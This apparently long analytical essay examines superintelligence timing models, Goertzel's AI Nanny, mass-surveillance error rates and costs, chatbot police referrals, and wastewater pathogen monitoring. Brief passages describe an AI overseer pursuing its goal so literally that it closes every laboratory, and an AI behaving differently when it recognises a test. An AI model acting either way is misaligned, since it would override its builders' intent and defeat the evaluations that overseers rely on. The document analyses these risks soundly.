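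State risks might also be larger than they look. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out an argument by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must usually stop civilisations from getting that far. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be just as visible, so the obstacle is probably something else. If it lies ahead of humanity, other dangers that come before AI deserve more weight. But the obstacle may well lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins. It could also be an AI that destroys its makers but doesn't colonise space.

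### How long to wait

Let s be the chance each year that something other than the AI transition destroys civilisation. Let a(T) be the chance that the transition destroys it if people wait T years first. Assume for the moment that an aligned AI would end all other danger. Civilisation then has to survive T ordinary years and one transition, and its chance of surviving both is:

(1 − s)^T × (1 − a(T))

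Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, T × ln(1 − s) + ln(1 − a(T)). As T increases, the sum changes at the rate ln(1 − s) − a′/(1 − a), where a′ is the yearly change in a, a negative number while the transition is becoming safer. A little more waiting therefore helps as long as:

−a′/(1 − a) > −ln(1 − s)

When s is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly s. The left-hand side is the percentage by which the chance of a safe transition grows in a year. So people should wait as long as that percentage is larger than the yearly risk from everything else. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this kind.

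Suppose s is 0.2 per cent and the transition would have a 10 per cent chance of disaster today, falling by half a percentage point a year. The left-hand side is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 per cent, which is more than s, so waiting raises the chance of survival. If the risk falls by only a tenth of a point a year, the left-hand side is about 0.11 per cent and waiting lowers the chance of survival. The table gives the chance of survival in both cases, with s at 0.2 per cent and at 1 per cent.

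| Yearly risk from other causes | Yearly fall in AI risk | Survival if launched now | Survival after waiting 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.5 points | 90% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 90% | 88.4% |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 90% | 81.8% |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 90% | 75.2% |

With s at 0.2 per cent, the break-even fall is 0.18 percentage points a year. Nobody can measure the risk of the transition to the nearest ten points, let alone to the nearest 0.2. The value of s is also a guess. Ord's 8 per cent for other inventions, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.09 per cent a year, less than half the figure used here. But his estimates cover only existential catastrophes, and Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity dead is easier to reach.

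The inequality also covers only the short term. If alignment research achieved nothing for ten years and then a breakthrough cut the risk from 10 per cent to 2, a′ would be zero in the first year, so the inequality would count against waiting. But people who waited the full ten years would have a 96 per cent chance of survival instead of 90. McAleese assumes that AI risk falls in a straight line because more researchers and more relevant experiments will make up for the easy problems running out. That is possible, but he gives no data for it, and whether waiting lowers total risk depends heavily on how AI risk falls over time.

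The calculation can still help assess a particular date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, waiting twelve more years at a background risk of 0.2 per cent a year would add about a 2.4 per cent chance of some other catastrophe. The delay would lower total risk if it brought the AI risk below about 7.8 per cent. That seems a modest reduction for twelve years of research to achieve, provided that the research continues and nobody builds a superintelligence in secret.

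### If other dangers remain

The assumption that an aligned AI would end all other danger is the weakest part of the model. An AI aligned with one government might serve it in a war, and two states might each have such an AI. Even an AI aligned with everyone could fail to foresee a freak accident in a physics laboratory.

Suppose that a successful launch lowers the yearly risk to some smaller number u instead of to zero. Delay then adds only s − u to the yearly risk, because people would have faced u anyway. They should wait while −a′/(1 − a) is greater than roughly s − u. In the slow case above, where AI risk fell by a tenth of a point a year, this changes the answer from launching to waiting if the aligned AI removes less than about 55 per cent of the other risk. If it made the other risks worse, reducing them would no longer be a reason to launch it at all.

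Even with no delay before launch, whether an aligned AI lowers total risk depends on the period considered. If launching it today carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying civilisation but otherwise halves the other dangers, civilisation's chance of surviving a century is about 81 per cent with the launch and 82 per cent if the AI is never launched. Over two centuries, the chance is 74 per cent with the launch and 67 per cent without it, because the launch risk is taken only once while the reduction in other dangers continues. So anyone who argues for building aligned AI because it would reduce most other risks has to say by how much and over what period.

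### Weaker AI on the way

So far we have held s constant, but it will probably change. Before anyone has a superintelligence, many people will have systems nearly as capable, and those may raise the risk during the years that a delay would add. Bostrom's examples include specialised AI that spreads the ability to make new bioweapons, vast swarms of autonomous drones, and a race so tense that it leads to a major war. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, since new medicines need long trials.

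*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers a century of ideas and inventions compressed into a decade. The century from 1925 to 2025 brought penicillin and the structure of DNA, as well as the atomic bomb and modern biological and chemical weapons. If the danger from new inventions arrived ten times as fast, the yearly risk of 0.09 per cent derived from Ord's figures would rise to about 0.9 per cent. That exceeds the 0.56 per cent gained by waiting in the favourable case, so waiting would raise total risk.

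The same AI systems might also speed up alignment research. If that research also went ten times as fast, AI risk would fall by five percentage points a year, from 10 per cent to zero in two years, and a short wait would be well worth it. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether alignment research or weapon design gains more from early AI. A laboratory can use its models for safety experiments straight away, but a weapon designer can start just as soon and has less need to be right every time.

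Instead of delaying everything, governments could restrict the uses of AI that raise s while allowing those that lower a, or spend the waiting time on vaccines and air filters. Lowering s makes waiting less risky, which is partly why McAleese recommends working on the other existential risks.

### Whose survival?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the most detailed recent work on timing, favours an earlier launch than the 0.2 per cent calculation does, because it asks what would be best for people who are already alive. They face a steady risk of death from age and illness even without a catastrophe. Bostrom assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is the average if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice were between launching immediately and never launching, a launch would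 raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of extinction, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. Because a developer can also wait, Bostrom adds time to the model. Its structure stays nearly the same, but a 2.5 per cent annual chance of death (one in 40) replaces s. If alignment research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year, somebody who wants civilisation to survive and puts s at 0.2 per cent should wait until the transition risk falls to about 1.9 per cent. On Bostrom's simplest timing model, people alive now should accept a risk of about 18.6 per cent.

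A government that fears for its own survival would fall between the two. If it saw a 1 per cent chance each year that a rival would destroy it, and cared about nothing else, the same arithmetic would lead it to launch once the risk fell to about 8.7 per cent. This is worrying because the decision is likely to rest with a frightened government or a company run by mortal people, rather than with someone representing all future generations. Better safety techniques might lower the risk enough for such a government to accept it, even though it would still be too high for civilisation as a whole.

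Bostrom doesn't claim that the interests of existing people settle when to build superintelligence. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left this for future work "which might never get done". The short delays he arrives at are therefore not advice on protecting civilisation. In *Superintelligence* he had judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI, which makes long delays look much better.

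Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest after developers have a working system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. a(T) would therefore drop steeply at that point, and a pause there would improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to be swift depends on his count of existing lives, but the case for pausing before wide deployment applies on either view.

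Tests during the pause could help developers decide when to end it. In one version of his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its level of risk. Such tests quickly expose a very risky system but distinguish poorly between a system with a 10 per cent risk and one with a 20 per cent risk. If the risks stayed fixed, six passes in a row would only double the odds in favour of the safer one. Real tests may be better, or worse if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

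Someone would also have to enforce a delay. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, and that enforcing one might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Cheaper computers would also make it easier for small groups to build the forbidden system. So a long delay may require much of the monitoring that people hoped a superintelligence would make unnecessary, and s should also include the harm from that monitoring.

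### Does a safe overseer need alignment first?

Goertzel's Nanny is meant to avoid the trade-off by holding s close to zero while people take as long as they need to make the final transition safe. His case depends on a Nanny being much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to improve itself without limit. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that building one may require solving all, or nearly all, of the same problems. The builders would still have to specify what the Nanny should protect, make it keep those goals, and succeed on the first attempt with a machine that can outwit them.

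Whether the Nanny lowers total risk depends on how risky it is to build. In the slow case, where AI risk falls by 0.1 percentage points a year, a perfect Nanny could keep the world safe for a century, until the risk of the final transition reached zero. Building it would be worthwhile if doing so carried less than the 10 per cent risk of launching a superintelligence today. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that the two risks are about equal, building the Nanny would not lower total risk. In the fast case, people could wait 20 years without a Nanny and have a 96.1 per cent chance of survival, so building one would be worthwhile only if the risk of doing so were below 3.9 per cent. The Nanny is most valuable when alignment research is slow, but that is also when a safe one is hardest to build.

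Goertzel answers the fear that the Nanny would turn on people by arguing that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, while an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. The researcher Steve Omohundro argues that almost any AI would seek resources and power, but Goertzel thinks this applies to AIs that compete with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have.

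This second answer is incomplete. McAleese, summarising Bostrom, explains that an AI may acquire resources whether or not it has competitors, because they are useful for almost any goal. A Nanny built to prevent dangerous inventions could close every laboratory simply by pursuing that goal more literally than its builders meant, without becoming selfish or changing its goals. Goertzel's rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose might prevent this, if the Nanny predicted public opinion correctly and its builders managed to define "oppose".

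Turchin's narrow AI police avoids much of this difficulty, since a classifier that flags suspicious purchases doesn't need a complete theory of human values. However, its limited abilities would leave more of the other risk in place. It could find people assembling a known weapon, but it couldn't deal with a war between states or a surprise in a physics experiment.

### A single overseer

Even a Nanny that worked perfectly at first could fail later. A software update could introduce an error, an insider could tamper with it, or it could meet a situation in which following its goals led to something nobody had intended. It would reduce the world's existing state risks but add a new one, its own yearly chance of failure. In the slow case, suppose that building the Nanny carried no risk, but that it had one chance in a thousand each year of going catastrophically wrong. Over the century of waiting,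 this would add up to a risk of about 9.5 per cent, which would remove almost all of the advantage over launching a superintelligence immediately.

Ordinary governments fail more often than that, but usually in only one country at a time, and people elsewhere can resist or take in the refugees. A world overseer would have removed everyone able to resist it as part of its job, so its failure might lead to extinction, or to lock-in under whatever values it had when it went wrong. Goertzel accepts that the project would carry some risk and wants people to gain experience with the Nanny before giving it much power. That would help with faults that show up early, but less with faults that appear only once nobody can overrule it.

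Several overseers could check one another. For example, any drastic action could require two out of three to agree. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least two failing in the same year would be about three in a million. But their failures are unlikely to be independent, because developers train their systems in similar ways on much the same data, so a flaw in one may well be a flaw in all. Overseers built by different states would probably be more varied, but each state might want its own to prevail over the others.

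## Watching people: cost, accuracy and the problem of rare threats

Whoever oversees the world, whether a superhuman AI or an ordinary police force, has to pick out a very small number of dangerous people from more than eight billion. Bostrom imagines how this might work in his High-tech Panopticon but says little about how many mistakes it would make. Simple arithmetic and the record of the smaller systems that schools, police, spies and AI companies already run help answer that question.

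### From the tag to the arrest

Everybody in the Panopticon wears a tag around the neck with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. It has a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI algorithms interpret in real time to classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

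If the algorithms detect something suspicious, they relay the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. There a "freedom officer" reviews the video and audio. The officer can ask the wearer, through the tag, for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. Bostrom expects arrests or other penalties only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings.

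The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the monitoring. The system would show an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating.

This might work better than it sounds if the 100 citizens judged independently. If each had a 5 per cent chance of voting against an innocent wearer and a 20 per cent chance of voting against a plotter, the vote would clear about 97 per cent of innocent wearers and pass on more than 99 per cent of plotters. But a camera angle that made a bicycle pump look like a rifle would probably fool most of the citizens in the same way.

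Bostrom says the feasibility of this monitoring depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they differ from things people are allowed to do. Officers would have many chances to stop someone who spends six months growing a virus, but might have only a minute to stop someone with a battery and two sheets of glass. That person would probably ignore a warning given through the tag.

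### A hundred and forty dollars

Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He doesn't claim that anyone can build such a system for that price.

Bostrom's claim that the cost would be less than 1 per cent of world GDP is now correct, though only just at market exchange rates. At $140 per person, monitoring about 8.3 billion people would cost $1.16 trillion a year. World GDP in 2026 is a little over $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is about 0.95 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, world GDP is around $215 trillion and the share is about 0.54 per cent. When Bostrom's paper appeared in 2019, $140 per person came to more than 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates, so his claim held only at purchasing-power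 parity.

Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras, chips and computing, which countries buy at world prices. Purchasing-power parity is more relevant to the officers' wages. With either measure, the average understates the burden on poor countries. In a country that produces $1,000 per person each year, $140 is 14 per cent of GDP. Richer countries would have to pay for the poorer ones or leave gaps in the system, and Bostrom thinks a single gap could cause it to fail.

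An existing contract gives a rough idea of the price of software. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, are paying Omnilert $2.6 million over three years to scan images from 9,500 cameras for guns, according to The Baltimore Banner. That is about $91 per camera per year for software that looks for one kind of object. A freedom tag would also need hardware, data transmission and storage, and its software would have to recognise almost any dangerous activity. But a buyer of eight billion tags could expect a discount, so $140 looks optimistic today but not absurd.

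The human officers could easily cost more than the machines. If each wearer set off one alarm a month and an officer needed five minutes to deal with it, the world would need about 4.6 million officers. With one alarm a day it would need 140 million, and at $10 an hour their wages alone would be about $300 per wearer a year, more than twice the whole budget. Estimating the system's cost therefore requires knowing how often it raises false alarms.

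Bostrom also thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. However, his argument from black balls doesn't extend to using the system against ordinary crime.

### Eight thousand plotters among eight billion people

Suppose that everyone in the apocalyptic residual, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, is plotting mass destruction. A detector catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 7,920 plotters, misses 80, and flags about 8 million innocent people.

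A person whom this detector flags therefore has only about one chance in a thousand of being a plotter. Many people who hear that a detector is 99 per cent accurate assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly guilty, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect (the base rate is the share of plotters in the whole population). This detector is very good, but it produces many false alarms because there are so many innocent people.

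Bostrom thinks that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The detector flags about 1,010 innocent people per plotter, about ten times as many as even a terrified public would accept. To meet Bostrom's figure while still catching 99 per cent of plotters, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. The government would still imprison 792,000 innocent people.

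Governments could use milder measures than imprisonment. Bostrom suggests requiring only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tag, or barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials an attack requires. Wrongly flagging someone would then do them much less harm, so the public might tolerate more mistakes.

The 80 missed plotters may matter more than the 8 million false alarms. To miss fewer than one plotter on average, the detector would have to catch more than 99.9875 per cent of them, missing fewer than one in 8,000. Even an average of one miss leaves about a 63 per cent chance that at least one plotter gets through. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the detector would have to miss no more than one plotter in 800,000.

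Whether civilisation could withstand 80 missed plotters depends on how deadly their weapons are. Together, they would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation if each killed 15 million people. If a single attacker could kill billions, a detector that stopped 7,920 of 8,000 plotters would achieve almost nothing.

The error rates also need a time period. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people every day, it will raise 8 million false alarms a day worldwide. If these fall at random, about 31 per cent of humanity will be wrongly flagged at least once within a year.

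### Looking again

Police don't normally arrest people based on a single alarm, and a second check can help a lot. The table shows what happens if the same detector examines everyone twice and its two results are independent.

| Rule | Plotters found | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One look | 7,920 | 80 | 8 million |
| Flag anyone who looks suspicious both times | 7,841 | 159 | 8,000 |
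| Flag anyone who looks suspicious at least once | 7,999 | 0.8 | 16 million |

Requiring two alarms removes nearly all the false alarms, so about half of the people still under suspicion are plotters, but it also doubles the number of missed plotters. Accepting either alarm brings the expected number of missed plotters below one, but leaves 16 million innocent people to investigate.

A natural way to combine the two rules is to flag generously at first and then investigate in stages, with a database check, a conversation and finally a visit. This is feasible if the alarms come once a year. Spending ten hours on each of 16 million suspects would occupy about 89,000 investigators, which is fewer than the number of police officers in many countries. However, any stage that can clear innocent people can also clear a plotter by mistake. The generous first stage already misses 0.8 plotters on average,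 so to keep the total below one, all the later stages together can wrongly clear no more than one plotter in 40,000.

The results also won't be fully independent. A man who repairs old radios and collects glass will look suspicious every time the software examines him. If one in ten of the innocent people flagged at the first look resembles a plotter closely enough to keep being flagged, requiring two alarms still leaves about 807,000 innocent suspects, or about 103 for each plotter found, slightly more than Bostrom's figure. To clear these people, investigators need evidence that more cameras won't provide, such as a look inside the man's workshop or an interview with a colleague who knows what the glass is for.

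It is difficult to know how many plotters the detector would miss because there are few past plots to test it on. False alarms are easy to measure because there are plenty of innocent people to test. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses fewer than one plotter in 8,000, testers would have to try it on about 24,000 plots and see it catch every one. There have not been that many plots to destroy civilisation. Testers could have actors stage some, but this would test the detector only on the kinds of plot that the testers had thought of.

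Plotters would also adapt. They could find out what sets off an alarm by having harmless friends do odd things and seeing who gets investigated. They could also divide the work so that each person's share looked innocent. A detector that caught 99 per cent of plotters in its first year might therefore catch far fewer in its third, with no change in the number of false alarms to reveal the decline.

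### A bag of crisps

Guns should be much easier to recognise than plots, because they have a distinctive shape. In a survey of 157 American school leaders reported in *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026), 25 per cent said they used AI to monitor camera feeds for threats or fights. The sample is small, but the technology is no longer unusual.

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The company's human reviewers agreed that the image resembled a gun and forwarded it, The Baltimore Banner reported that week.

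According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police colleague had cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The first officer from the local precinct arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found the crisp packet.

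Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of his hand rather than the bag. Fewer than 1 per cent of the system's thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to contact the police. The students who were held that evening have since sued, and they allege that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the alert did carry that rating, this is a case of base-rate neglect that any principal might fall into, since the screen would show "90 per cent" but not how rarely students bring guns to school.

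The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the county has 12 false positives a day, which is about one per camera every two years. That rate is low for a single camera, but if freedom tags were equally reliable, 8.3 billion of them would produce more than 10 million false alarms a day, even if they detected only guns.

Better procedures can prevent some of the harm without better software. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends its alerts only to the security team, who often find a child with a toy and call the parents. The district's director of school safety told the Banner that it had seen no false positives, presumably meaning none that got past his team. He called the Kenwood incident "highly unusual".

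The city of Baltimore, a separate school district, uses a different system, made by Evolv, to scan people as they enter its schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the system handles 14,000 entries each morning in 27 schools and that about 30 per cent of them set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all caused by things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. A school official thought that they were deterring students from bringing weapons. She may be right, but the scanners would also have found almost nothing if hardly any students had wanted to bring weapons anyway, or if the scanners had missed nearly every weapon.

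AI weapons detection systems sometimes miss weapons. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes how a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a classmate dead in January 2025 while Omnilert's camera-based gun detection system was running. The gun was never visible to a camera. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners and later stabbed another student. The scanners have also helped find weapons, including a loaded gun in a backpack, but Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI has prevented a shooting in a school or similar place.

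Staff can also lose patience with false alarms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that a school had switched off a detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns. People watching for threats that could end civilisation could wait decades for a genuine alarm, and few officials would still take alarms seriously after a thousand false ones.

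### Strange behaviour, number plates and telephones

The Panopticon's software would have to recognise suspicious behaviour as well as objects, a task called video anomaly detection. In 2018 Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah released a widely used test set of 1,900 surveillance videos, some showing burglaries, fights and explosions. Their detector, given a moment of trouble and an ordinary moment, rated the trouble as more suspicious about 75 per cent of the time. Later systems have passed 85 per cent.

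Automated video detectors can help a guard choose which of 50 screens to look at. They are nowhere near accurate enough to find one person in a million, since a detector that scores 90 per cent still ranks an ordinary moment as more suspicious than a real incident in one comparison out of ten. Explosions are also easier to detect than the preparations for them.

Reading licence plates is simpler, because a plate has one correct reading. Flock Safety, an American company, has advertised more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. But even a correct reading can mislead. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a mother and four girls out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana.

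A network like this is much better at following a suspect than at finding one. It relies on a list of wanted cars, and a plotter's car may not be on that list before an attack. In the staged investigation described above, plate readers could help police check the story of someone whom other evidence had already brought to their attention.

Intelligence agencies have tried to find suspects who were not on any list. Slides from 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked describe SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched the phone records of some 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. It looked for people whose travel and calls resembled those of known couriers. In one test it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of people while missing half of the couriers, and a refined version cut false alarms to 0.008 per cent. Among 55 million people, those rates give about 99,000 and 4,400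 innocent suspects.

SKYNET had hardly any past cases to learn from, because its designers had only seven known couriers for the test. The person with the highest score was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. It would be hard to clear him by collecting more phone records, because he did travel like a courier. Agencies now have far better software, but that doesn't give them more known couriers to learn from, and they seldom publish error rates.

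### When the chatbot's owner calls the police

People tell chatbots things that cameras can't capture. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs that a user plans to hurt someone and sends them to "a small team trained on our usage policies" (OpenAI, quoted in CP24, 2026). The reviewers can ban the account or refer the user to law enforcement. In early 2026, the threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (1News, 2026).

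This is the kind of staged investigation that the Panopticon would need, and it has already missed a killer. In June 2025 the software flagged an account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that human reviewers banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The ban hadn't kept the user off ChatGPT, because a second account escaped detection, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

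In a similar case, a woman in San Francisco alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged her stalker's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company restored it after a human review. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that police arrested the man in January 2026 and that he faced charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, the software correctly flagged the account in both cases, and the people reviewing its alerts made the wrong decision.

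Blaming the reviewers would be too simple. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and its employees know of no violence by him since. On the published evidence, he looked at least as dangerous as the Tumbler Ridge killer. A rule strict enough to catch the killer would very probably have sent police to the teenager's door too, though many parents at his school would have wanted that.

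OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fiction, history and the news among the harmless reasons people discuss violence. But the company has become much more willing to refer users to the police, and says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account. According to Mint, it used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in three months, a pace roughly 27 to 53 times the old one. Anthropic also refers users, and Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases within six weeks.

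Some referrals appear to have worked. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article based on a story in the German newspaper Bild, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described in detail how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a firearm.

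Clearly mistaken referrals are harder to document than missed ones. In the closest public case, police in Brazil accused a farmer of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only the man's side of the conversation. If so, the chatbot's replies might matter a lot, because they could show that it was encouraging him or playing a part in a story. But nobody has shown that the referral was wrong.

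It may be impossible to show that a report to police prevented an attack, because nobody learns whether a person stopped before doing anything would have gone through with it. Innocent people also have good reasons to keep quiet about a police visit, whereas missing a killer leads to deaths and a public inquiry. Companies therefore hear much more about their misses than about their false alarms, which pushes them towards reporting more people. The Panopticon's designers would face the same uncertainty, so they could not safely use its arrests as examples of real plots when training the next version.

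Reporting is easier when a company doesn't have to predict what somebody will do. An illegal image, unlike most violent fantasies, is evidence by itself. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to give referrals by country, and it hasn't said how many of the 200 led to an arrest or a charge. Without data on outcomes, outsiders can't estimate how many innocent people the company reports for each dangerous one. The company's figures also won't cover plotters who download an open model and run it at home, where no company can read their conversations.

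## Watching pathogens, materials and treaty compliance

Someone planning an attack with an open model run at home still needs materials for the weapon, and making an engineered virus may well begin with an order for synthetic DNA. Targeted monitoring can detect traces like this while ignoring almost everything else people do. It intrudes on privacy far less than the freedom tag, but it protects only against hazards somebody has decided to look for, and only if somebody acts on the alarm.

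### Finding a virus in the sewers

The more kinds of pathogen a sewage test can find, the worse it tends to be at finding any particular one. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods. PCR tests are fast and seldom miss their target, but they detect only sequences chosen in advance, so they can't find anything new. Hybrid capture uses molecular probes to pull out the genetic material of a long list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, but it costs more and usually takes at least several days. Most American programmes use PCR, since tracking a known disease such as measles is more useful to a city health department than searching for engineered viruses that may never appear.

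Dilution makes viruses in sewage hard to detect by metagenomic sequencing. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from four sewage studies with local infection rates to estimate what share of the genetic fragments would come from a given virus if 1 per cent of the population caught it in a week. For the virus that causes Covid-19, the estimates ranged across the studies from about 240 fragments in a billion to fewer than one. Sewers carry different amounts of rain and industrial waste, and laboratories prepare their samples differently.

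They then estimated the yearly cost of finding a similar virus at one site, counting it as found once 100 of its fragments were detected. In a city of a million people, the table's two rows correspond to 10,000 and 100 infections.

| Share of people infected by the time of detection | Most favourable study | Middle study | Least favourable study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
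| 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | over $1 billion |

Hybrid capture cut the cost of the earlier detection by a factor of 24 to 29 in the two studies that used it. But the virus detected was one the method targeted, and the method may make unexpected viruses harder to find.

AI helps mainly with reading the results. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from sewage, which did well on tests of recognising human pathogens. SecureBio already gives frontier models the fragments that its software flags, and they settle the clear cases, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80 per cent. It has not published how often the models dismiss fragments they should have passed on. That error rate matters more than the reduction in work, because nobody will look again at a fragment that a model has wrongly cleared.

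The network SecureBio runs with university laboratories was processing sewage from twenty American cities by October 2025. It once flagged a genetically engineered virus that turned out to come from vaccine development near one of the sites. It has also detected measles 21 times, including once when there was a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio points out that measuring the network's sensitivity would also require counting the measles cases it missed.

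Federal funding for wastewater monitoring is shrinking in the United States. Adalja and colleagues report that about $360 million a year supported some 1,500 sites covering 45 per cent of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in the 2026 budget year, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. A cheaper network might be possible, since a programme in Houston does metagenomic tests for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing 1,000 sewer systems twice a week would cost $52 million a year. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to spend up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic system with AI analysis.

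The Houston price works out at $52,000 a year per site. In Grimm and colleagues' most favourable estimate, that is about enough to detect a gut virus like norovirus after 1 per cent of people have caught it. They thought a respiratory virus would require much more. Sequencing costs are falling, so this comparison may be too pessimistic, but a cheap network could cover most of the country and still be rather late to detect a new respiratory virus like Covid.

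Nasal swabs might detect respiratory viruses better than sewage sampling does. In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) estimated that, with a budget of roughly $1 million a year for either method, swabs would be about twice as sensitive as sewage to an engineered virus shed like the Covid virus. They warned that they knew many of their inputs only to within a factor of ten. SecureBio has since collected over 16,000 swabs in Boston. Unlike sewage sampling, swabbing requires persuading thousands of people to take part.

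### What two weeks are worth

An outbreak that doubles every four days doubles 3.5 times in two weeks, growing by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11.3. If it has reached 10,000 people, it had infected only about 880 two weeks earlier. Finding an outbreak t days sooner divides the number of people already infected by 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

Officials can easily waste this advantage. If they spend ten of the fourteen days confirming the result and arguing about what to do, their head start falls to four days and the factor of 11 to a factor of 2. If their measures then don't stop the growth, the outbreak still reaches 10,000, only later. For the outbreak to shrink, each infected person must infect fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect 2.5 people, the response has to prevent more than 60 per cent of infections.

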